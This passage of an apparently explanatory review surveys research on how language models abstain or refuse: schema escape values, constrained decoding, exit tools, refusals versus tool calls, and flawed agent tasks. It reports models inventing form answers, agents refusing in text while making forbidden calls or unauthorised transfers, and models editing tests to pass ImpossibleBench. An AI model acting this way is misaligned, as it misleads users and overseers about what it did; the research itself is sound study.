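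Far more replies, 56.6% with the neutral prompt, treated the bad data as a real result, for example by reporting that a user had no profile. Singh counts these as fabrications. That seems harsh when the data was an empty list, which can mean either that no record exists or that the lookup failed. An explicit error code would remove the ambiguity.

Keeping the tool's output beside the agent's reply also allows an automatic check. Singh proposes flagging replies that mention privacy or policy when the tool returned nothing. Under the neutral prompt, the check raised no false alarms, but it missed the one invented restriction because the model had described that restriction as a limit on its own functions.

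Even if the code and the words agree and are both true, the reader may not learn enough to act. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact rules the family out, but the model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will still reject it because of the home.

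Let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a denial, leaving aside what the person is asking for, and let $C$ be the facts in the explanation that the person could change. Changing those facts can reverse the decision only if

$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $C$ contains the assets but not the home, so it misses one of the two sets. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar V examined, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the denials with several reasons. Across 20 models, between 23% and 99% of a model's explanations for such cases could lead to a different outcome, and the strongest models scored 92% or more. Asking for every rule that applied helped all the open models that had room to improve.

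A status field that holds only one category has the same weakness, so it should accept a list. None of these experiments compares the category code with the reason given in the text beside it. A developer could make this comparison by having a judge label the reason in each text without seeing the code, then counting how often the label and code match for each category.

When a refusal follows from a fixed rule, software can generate the code and the explanation from the same check so they don't disagree. For the ticket, a program can detect that the transcript is missing, set `insufficient_evidence`, list "transcript" as the missing item and add a standard sentence about how to request one. The model would need to write its own explanation only when no fixed list could cover the problem, as with Earth's second moon.

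## Do models decline when they must fill in a form or pick an option?

Software can set a field to `insufficient_evidence` by a fixed rule only if it can detect that evidence is missing, as when there is no transcript. For most fields, the model has to detect this and choose `insufficient_evidence` itself. If the form doesn't offer that option, a model without enough evidence has to invent an answer or break the format.

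### One question in several formats

*PhantomFill*, Usman's benchmark with the untranscribed tickets, also contains 40 invented social media posts. Each post shows engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting and varied only the answer format.

In the first format, the model wrote two to four sentences. In the second, it filled in a JSON form in which every field allowed an escape value, either `insufficient_evidence` for categories or null for text and lists. In the third, the form had no escape values and required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. The fourth used constrained decoding to enforce a form with escape values. The model had seen no replies, so any specific claim about the reaction was an invention. The table shows the percentage of trials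 in which each model made such a claim.

| Model | Free text | JSON with escape values | JSON without escape values | Constrained decoding with escape values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | no usable result |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
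| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | not tested |

Most of these figures come from 40 trials each, and Opus's JSON figures come from 53. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the forms with an escape value, and in all of the forms without one. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for prose (0% to 13%) and for the form without an escape value (91% to 100%) are far apart.

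Haiku and Opus often broke the format instead. When the form had no escape values, Haiku wrote a prose explanation in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These replies are honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat them as a crash. When escape values were available, Haiku always filled in the form but invented a reaction in 58% of trials, so adding them would have replaced many of its broken records with false ones.

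Usman also tested six models with a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut invention from 39% to 4%. With the no-escape form, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% because it set every field to null, and Opus still mostly avoided inventing. The test had only ten trials per model, but it suggests that teams switching from prose to JSON should check whether their instructions still work.

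### How much of this comes from the format?

Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. The results support this strongly for GPT-5.5 and much less for the others. Six of the nine open models already invented a reaction in more than 90% of their prose answers, so the form could raise that rate only slightly. Sonnet invented slightly less often in JSON than in prose. Apart from GPT-5.5, the clearest case is Gemma 4 e4B, whose rate rose from 65% in prose to 100% in the form without escapes. An escape value can help an open model: Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing a reaction in 40% of trials when it had one. Usman nevertheless writes in the summary that all nine open models ignored the escape.

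In 200 trials with constrained decoding and escape values, the five models tested never used an escape for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used one 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman infers that the models notice the escape and avoid it where using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that they rarely recognised in any format that information was missing, since they had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. The test included no model that reliably declines in prose.

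A form without escapes has no honest answer, so the 100% for GPT-5.5 shows that the model follows the format even when it can do so only by inventing an answer. Usman reached the commercial models through their companies' command-line coding tools, which may add system prompts. Usman argues that such prompts would only weaken the measured effect, but a prompt written for coding could just as easily strengthen it by encouraging a model to finish the task in the requested format.

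The posts and tickets are synthetic. Results on the posts didn't predict results on the tickets. Sonnet invented the crowd's mood in 90% of trials but invented nothing on the 20 untranscribed tickets. When the ticket form had no escapes, Sonnet and Haiku refused in prose every time, and Opus returned the JSON refusal of its own design. GPT-5.5 repeated its earlier pattern, inventing answers in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with escapes and 100% without them. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models weren't just avoiding the form. Sonnet may have invented nothing on the tickets because the form asked for the customer's exact words, where invention is more obvious than in a summary of a crowd's mood. Operators would have to test a model on their own forms to learn how it behaves on them.

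### Why categories are the weak point

On the ticket form without escapes, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood all 20 times and complaints 3 times. It never invented a quote, and instead filled that field with a disclaimer such as "no quote available". These counts contradict Usman's abstract, which says that the model quotes customers it never heard.

A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but a category field accepts only the listed values, each of which is a claim about the customer. The list of complaints must have at least one entry, but that entry can be a disclaimer because entries are text. However, a dashboard might display a disclaimer such as "no quote available" as the customer's words.

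*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Apple for extracting data from images, gives models a rule for required fields they can't read. Unless the schema specifies a default, the model should enter "#" for text, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field and the first listed value for a category. A program can recognise "#" as a gap, but the other placeholders look like data. If "frustrated" came first in the list of moods, the model would enter it for every ticket where it couldn't read the customer's mood.

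The same prompt tells models never to invent values. Feng and colleagues also applied these rules when generating the benchmark's data, so a model that marked a gap differently could lose points.

### Repairing a schema

Here is a schema for the support tickets with the same weakness as Usman's:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "enum": ["frustrated", "calm", "pleased"]
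    },
    "main_complaints": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 1
    },
    "representative_quote": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": [
    "customer_sentiment", "main_complaints", "representative_quote"
  ]
}
```

The repaired version gives every field an honest way to stay unanswered and adds a field for the reason:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
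  "properties": {
    "missing_evidence": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"enum": ["transcript", "ticket_history", "other"]}
    },
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "enum": ["frustrated", "calm", "pleased", "insufficient_evidence"]
    },
    "main_complaints": {
      "type": ["array", "null"],
      "items": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "representative_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
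  },
  "required": [
    "missing_evidence", "customer_sentiment",
    "main_complaints", "representative_quote"
  ]
}
```

For the untranscribed ticket, the model can now return "transcript" as the missing evidence, `insufficient_evidence` for the mood and null for the other two fields. An empty list of complaints, unlike null, means that the customer made no complaints. The fields are still required, so a program can treat an absent field as a fault and null as an abstention. Putting `missing_evidence` first may also help, because the model then writes what is missing before it fills in the mood, but Usman did not test the field order.

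Letting a model mark a field as null makes its errors easier to sort. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data into complex schemas, distinguishes between a field with a value, a null field and a field absent from the output. It is an omission if the model leaves out a field whose value is in the document, and a hallucination if the model supplies a value when the document has none. An operator who only counts wrong fields can't tell whether a model abstains too much or too little.

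Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents in a second benchmark named *ExtractBench*, which requires null for any field that a document leaves unanswered. They describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms. But they don't report how often it happens, because their main score combines invented values with misread and missing ones.

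On the hand-checked scanned forms, 16% of the fields had no marked location, mostly because they were blank. A system could therefore invent a value for every blank field and still get most fields right. An operator choosing a system would learn more about abstention from its error rate on blank fields than from its accuracy across all fields. The benchmark also comes from a company whose own product ranked first.

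### When the decoder permits abstention

Constrained decoding can make a model less likely to decline, even when the format permits an escape value. Suppose a model has to choose a tool for a request that none of its tools can handle, and `None` is a permitted answer. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to "There", the start of "There is no suitable tool", 0.1 to `None`, 0.2 to a weather tool and 0.1 to the other tools together (the numbers are invented). Constrained decoding removes "There" and rescales the rest, so the weather tool gets 0.5 and `None` gets 0.25. The probability of declining falls from 0.7 to 0.25 because most of it was on wording that the format forbids.

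Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this kind of choice with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each question appeared once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without one, in English and Korean. Every prompt included the instruction to return `None` if no tool applied. In one condition the model wrote freely, in a second the software stopped it after the first line, and in a third the decoder also restricted that line to the ten tool names and `None`.

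The restricted format reduced correct abstention in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with free writing, and did not clearly increase it in any. With the largest model in English, correct abstention fell from 57.0% to 48.2%. But the restriction helped models pick the right tool when there was one, which is why developers use it.

Stopping the model early and restricting its vocabulary can have opposite effects on abstention. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered abstention by 20.0 points, and restricting the vocabulary restored 19.5. But the restriction helped mostly by making output readable. Of the 698 abstentions it turned from wrong to right, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

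Lee also measured how much probability the decoder removed from each answer's first token. The amount removed did not predict the loss up to about 48%, but predicted it strongly above that. This fits the weather example, where banning the model's preferred wording changes the decision. Lee's models often abstained when they wrote freely, so the study could test whether the format reduces abstention, which Usman's constrained trials could not. The result was also milder, since the format made abstention less common but did not eliminate it.

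### Missing and misleading evidence

Small models can abstain reliably by filling in a form in some settings. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. Constrained decoding enforced a JSON form with fields for the decision ("answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions for which no passage contained the answer.

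Two of these models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had never used the escape value for sentiment in Usman's constrained trials. In Setiawan's test, they answered less than 4% of the unanswerable questions, even without the instruction to abstain. The models may find a separate field for the whole decision easier to use than an escape value in each list, or they may find it easier to notice that a name is missing from a passage than to resist guessing a mood. Neither study separates these explanations, but a developer with a small model could try adding a decision field to the form.

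The same field worked badly when a passage contained a false answer. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one, for example changing the name of the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The other four passages did not contain the answer. With the instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%.

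It is debatable whether the models should have abstained here. The prompt told them to use only the passages, and one passage gave a clear answer that no other passage contradicted. From memory alone, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no basis for rejecting the false name. An `insufficient_evidence` value has the same limit. If the software attached another customer's transcript to the ticket, the model would appear to have all the evidence it needed to fill in the form.

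Setiawan also tried checking each answer against what the model remembered and abstaining if the two conflicted. This cut the answer rate to 13.3% on misleading passages, but also cut it from 79.3% to 33.4% on good ones. A second check used a separate model to look for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer. With it, the answer rate was 14.0% on misleading passages and 54.7% on good ones. Setiawan treats both checks as diagnostic tests and doesn't recommend deploying them.

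### When an escape value attracts too many answers

Adding an escape value can also make models abstain more than they should. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent small commercial models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect.

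Ling and colleagues argue that these abstentions don't express genuine uncertainty, because the models could often answer once "Unknown" was removed. But on the problems they had abstained from, their forced answers were right only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If each problem had that 66% chance, a model following Chow's rule would abstain whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about twice the reward for a right one. In a sample of the models' reasoning on such problems, a separate classifier labelled 40.6% as reaching the right answer and 37.4% as reaching a wrong one. Many of these abstentions may therefore be reasonable.

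However, when asked to explain their abstentions, the models called the problem unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, even though it had a definite answer. A program that recorded these explanations would attribute the abstentions to defective questions rather than to the model's difficulty in solving them.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Models might also use a vague category in a real form as an unofficial escape. GPT-5.5 described the unseen reaction in Usman's test as "mixed", which could be a claim about the crowd or the closest available substitute for "unknown". An explicit escape value would let a program distinguish the two, but the operator should still check how often the model chooses it on tickets that do have transcripts.

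### Multiple choice with no right answer

A multiple-choice question works like a form with one category field. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with only two options, both wrong, and told them to reply only with A or B. The ideal reply broke the format by pointing out the problem or giving the right answer. GPT-4o did this in less than 1% of cases, even when warned that the right answer might be missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it 99% of the time with the warning and almost never without it.

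Recent models do much better when they have a way to abstain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and told models to reply `ABSTAIN` if none of the remaining choices was correct. The table also shows how often models still chose a wrong option on questions they had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, when the right answer was present.

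| Model | Abstained, all questions | Chose a wrong option, questions solved earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column shows that Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option on almost one in five questions that it could reliably solve, so lack of knowledge isn't the only cause. Qwen3-8B's figures are less certain, because only 77% of its replies were complete and readable enough to count. The problem was worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini abstained only 53.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 59.7%. Abstaining may be easier in mathematics because a model can work out the answer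 first and then look for it among the options.

The wording of the instruction mattered. When Kim and Jung only explained the scoring and said that `ABSTAIN` was allowed, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had solved earlier. Telling it to abstain when it was unsure did not help (32.5%), but telling it to abstain if no choice was correct reduced the figure to 9.1%. A model that has calculated an answer may not be unsure, so the instruction about missing answers fits better.

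Changing the penalty for a wrong choice had almost no effect. For GPT-5-mini, the rate stayed between 12.8% and 13.2% whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. But a correct answer earned 4 points throughout, so Chow's rule gives thresholds of only 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. Under all three, the model should answer unless it has strong doubts, so a model that was sure of its answer, rightly or wrongly, would behave the same way. Moon's test with thresholds up to 0.9 is better evidence that models tend to disregard a stated threshold.

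Kim and Jung excluded 119 of the original 1,237 mathematics questions, for example because another option was equivalent to the answer they had removed. In one question, they had removed the labelled answer, 1:4, but left 15:60, which is the same ratio. The exclusions raised GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 79.8% to 85.6%, so careless removal of answers can make a model look worse than it is.

### Refusing in words and answering with a letter

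Multiple-choice formats can also hide safety refusals. WMDP is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers use such tests to help judge how dangerous a model might be. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the questions both as multiple choice and as open questions.

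The models repeatedly refused some of the open questions but almost never refused when they had to reply with a letter. They chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on the rest. The score therefore measured what the models knew, not whether they would refuse to explain it. Safety training that taught a model to refuse all such questions in ordinary conversation might leave its score unchanged.

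An evaluator measuring a model's hazardous knowledge may prefer the letter format because refusals don't obscure the results. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would respond to a user needs to ask open questions as well, as Epifantsev and colleagues recommend, because the letter format alone would be misleading. Most of the difference came from the instruction to reply with a single letter, so evaluators should report the exact instructions along with the score.

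Epifantsev and colleagues also propose an explanation based on the models' activations. When the models must answer with a letter, they settle on an answer within a few layers, without the gradual build-up towards refusal seen with open questions. When the researchers disabled ten components that favour answer letters in Llama, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Refusal did not return in Qwen. The behavioural result is clear for these two small models, but the proposed mechanism is tentative.

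## Does a model that refuses in words also decline through its tools?

An instruction to reply with a single letter can hide a refusal that the same model would give in conversation. Tools create a different problem, because an agent can refuse in its text and still carry out the request through a tool call. Checking only the text would then miss that the agent complied.

### Three ways to leave a conversation

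In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation and compared them. They were interested in AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, but their experiment also shows how much the form of an exit affects its use.

| Method | How the model leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calls a function offered for the purpose | Works only with models trained to call tools, which may forget the option in a long conversation |
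| String | Writes `SWITCHCONVERSATION` in its reply | The model may forget this option too, and the software has to keep the string out of the text the user sees |
| Question | Answers an inserted message asking whether it wants to leave, which the software then deletes | Extra computation after every reply, and answers that can depend on the order of the options |

The tool and the string need almost no extra computation, but both require a change to the system prompt, which could affect the model's other behaviour. The question doesn't require that change, and the software can use the tokens of the answer to get the probability that the model leaves.

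Three open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters continued real ChatGPT conversations from two public collections, writing a new reply to every user message. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

These rates are probably too high. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, and a separate test suggested that this can inflate exit rates up to fourfold. In one collection, 1,852 (22%) of the 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5 7B favoured leaving were also errors. If a user had been asking for translations, Qwen treated the question about leaving as more text to translate. If a user had forgotten to attach a document, Qwen treated the question as the document. Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only 3 of the errors, or 166 when it reasoned first.

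After adjusting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate the real rates at 0.06% to 7%. They seem to have used the largest overestimate for every model, so the result is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

The order of the options can change how often a model leaves. On 59 neutral prompts, Hermes 3 3B, which left unusually often, left 59% of the time when the question listed leaving first and 11% when it listed staying first. Rewording an exit method mostly changed how often models left, whereas switching to another method also changed which prompts they left. Ensign and colleagues had used the phrase "switch to a new interaction" because they thought models might leave less often if the option said "end the conversation". When they tested stronger wording, the results were mixed, and some models left more often. An operator therefore can't compare exit rates from two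 products that offer different exits.

### Leaving without refusing

Ensign and colleagues built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories, to compare models. The messages include harmful requests, disgusting topics and offers to rescue the model from its developer. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. About nine in ten messages concern harm, so these figures don't predict how often a model would leave ordinary conversations.

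A model's refusal rate on BailBench did not clearly predict its exit rate. In the real conversations, models left without refusing in 0% to 13% of cases. For the tool and the string, this is an estimate, because a model that leaves may write nothing else that could count as a refusal or an answer. Ensign and colleagues ran each prompt without the exit, measured how often the model refused, and multiplied the two probabilities:

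$$P(\text{leaves, no refusal}) \approx P(\text{leaves}) \times P(\text{no refusal}).$$

This estimate assumes that leaving and refusing are independent for a given prompt, so the real share of exits without refusal could be lower. For a model that leaves half the time and refuses half the time, the estimate is 25%, but the true share is 0% if the model leaves only when it would have refused.

Prompts designed to defeat safety training provide stronger evidence that refusing and leaving a conversation are different behaviours. These prompts tended to make two Qwen models refuse less but leave more, and the rate of leaving without refusing rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Models also refused but stayed in the conversation when a user claimed to have planted a bomb and asked for help hiding the evidence. Ensign and colleagues suggest that staying gives the model a chance to talk the user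 out of it.

A model can decline by calling a tool that wasn't meant for refusing. As a control, Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B a tool that only generated a random word. Qwen sometimes called it to avoid answering, and in one case its reasoning described this as a way to "deflect the query". Ling and colleagues' models had used the option "Cerulean" in much the same way. An auditor who counted only calls to the official exit would miss such cases.

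Whether a tool call has any effect also matters. In these experiments, calling the exit tool did not end the conversation, as the instructions stated. Qwen2.5 7B sometimes called it 5 to 15 times in a row, then stopped and answered the user.

In Anthropic's deployed version, the tool call closes the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end chats in its consumer products, as part of its work on AI welfare. Claude may do this only as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks for it. It should not do this if someone may be at imminent risk of harm. Once Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

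Anthropic now also uses the tool to enforce rules. Its ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models took effect in November 2026, and Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes ending the conversation as the primary enforcement measure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, the ban applies in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, as well as in the chat product. A conversation could therefore be closed because of abuse, repeated harmful requests or the user's own wish, so an auditor who only counts closures can't tell which was the reason.

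### Refusing and acting in the same run

Leaving a conversation has few effects outside it, but other tools can change records or spend money. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether refusals in text prevent forbidden tool calls. They gave six models tools for six regulated fields, including medicine and finance, and asked for data that the models should not access. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and a list of phrases to identify refusals.

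Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2% of the runs where it refused in text. A prompt that stressed safety lowered the rates to between 1.0% and 31.3% across the six models, but 219 such cases remained in total.

The paper describes the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but the scoring uses the final reply, after all tool calls have finished. An agent that opened a patient's record, then noticed the problem and declined to share the contents would count the same as one that refused and opened the record anyway. Some of the 211 cases may therefore be agents that decided to refuse only after making the call. The user gets no private data in either case, because a reply that contained any would not count as a refusal.

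Claude's rate is also low partly because it rarely used tools. With a neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, 76% to 89% included a forbidden call for each of the six models, including Claude.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked for textual refusals and tool calls in the same turn, which makes it less likely that a later change in the model's response explains the mismatch. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) one of 296 harmful requests, the address of a web page and a tool to fetch it. Textual refusals accompanied 33.6% of the resulting tool calls, ranging from 0% for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

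On average across the models, 74.5% of the replies that followed a call to fetch a page were harmful, so most calls weren't just checks made before deciding whether to help. Such a check could be reasonable, since fetching a page does no damage in itself.

A missing tool call was not a reliable sign of refusal either. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it usually answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of all its replies were harmful. A monitor that counted every missing call as a refusal would have recorded a 92.2% refusal rate.

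### The same request with and without tools

Other experiments compare how a model handles a request in chat and with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one that adds pressure to use them. Twenty rules define the forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or submitting a trade without the required approval.

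The main measure is the share of requests for which a model made an unsafe call once it had tools, counting only harmful requests that it refused in chat. A model therefore can't get a low score just by refusing often in chat. The table gives percentages for the version without added pressure. The last three columns separate the results by system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools | Neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
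|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 63 | 39 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 25 | 23 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 37 | 11 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. A chat-based safety test would not have shown this difference. The safety prompt helped every model, though it helped Mistral only slightly.

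Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The rate is low largely because Command R uses tools less in general. It called them for just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the other versions name particular ones. Naming a tool gives the model a more specific instruction to act, which could explain some of the gap.

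Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing only the instructions around the same harmful request. They started with ordinary chat, then added a system prompt that described the model as an agent. Next they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in conversation. Finally, they told it to act. The table gives percentage refusal rates for eight open models.

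| Model | Chat | Described as an agent | Tools visible, told to converse | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
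| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Calling the model an agent had no consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points compared with chat, even though the instructions in this version did not ask the models to use them. The full drop from chat to action was between 15.5 and 84.4 points.

The way refusals were measured also changed with the setting. In chat, a language model judged whether the reply was a refusal. Once the tools were visible, a program checked for calls to the functions that the harmful task required. The program would probably miss a harmful answer in prose, like those Mistral 7B gave in the web-page experiment, and count it as a refusal. If so, the true refusal rates in the last two columns are even lower than reported.

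Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' activations differed between harmful and harmless requests both in chat and with tools. With tools, however, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. Gupta and colleagues restored the activity associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model made no call at all.

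Training a model to refuse in writing can also reduce its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none of which contained a tool call. In three models, calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and these models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four lost useful behaviour. Two stopped fetching pages even for harmless requests, and one kept repeating the same tool-call tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, so developers should test tool calls separately after any such training.

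### Knowing when not to act

Many tasks that an agent shouldn't carry out involve no harmful intent. For example, a traveller might ask it to cancel a flight and book a later one when no later seat is available. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on this kind of task, using 263 pairs. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records.

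An agent scores on a pair of tasks only if it acts on the sound one and abstains on the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score more than 25% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the flawed tasks (79.0%) than on the sound ones (76.5%).

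Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The models got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a suitable tool, but only 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted. They were hardly more likely to refuse a flawed task when a mistake would change stored data. A judging model classed 63% of replies to those tasks as refusals, compared with 62% when the user had asked only for information.

Liu and colleagues count an abstention only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. For tasks that involve a change, it must also not take the critical action. Classifying all the runs on flawed tasks by both criteria gives four outcomes:

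| | Held back from the critical action | Did not hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Declined in words | 59.9% | 2.6% |
| Did not decline in words | 17.8% | 19.7% |

For tasks that ask only for information, there is no critical action to check, so the wording of the reply decides.

If silent halts counted as abstentions, the success rate would rise from 59.9% to 77.7%. Liu and colleagues exclude them because the user learns nothing from silence and may assume the agent has finished the job. A silent halt also doesn't show whether the agent noticed the flaw or got stuck.

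The 2.6% that declined only after acting may do the most damage, because the reply suggests that nothing happened. Seven models cancelled a flight before replying that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after stating that a required check was unavailable.

In tasks where the flaw became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had already returned the evidence, so more information would often not have helped. Newer models may do better, but in this sample, models that improved on ordinary tasks did not reliably improve at abstaining. Within several model families, one ability improved while the other got worse.

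### Does an explicit way to stop help?

Agents may also keep going because the software that runs them is built to have them try again. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A model can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a special case for 7 or editing the test.

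The models had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the software was designed to return feedback after each failed submission and have the model try again, so stopping had no effect on the process. The set-up was like a form without an escape value. Zhong and colleagues then added an exit that ended the run immediately if the model submitted the string `flag_for_human_intervention`.

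On tasks with directly contradictory tests, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Offering the option also slightly lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

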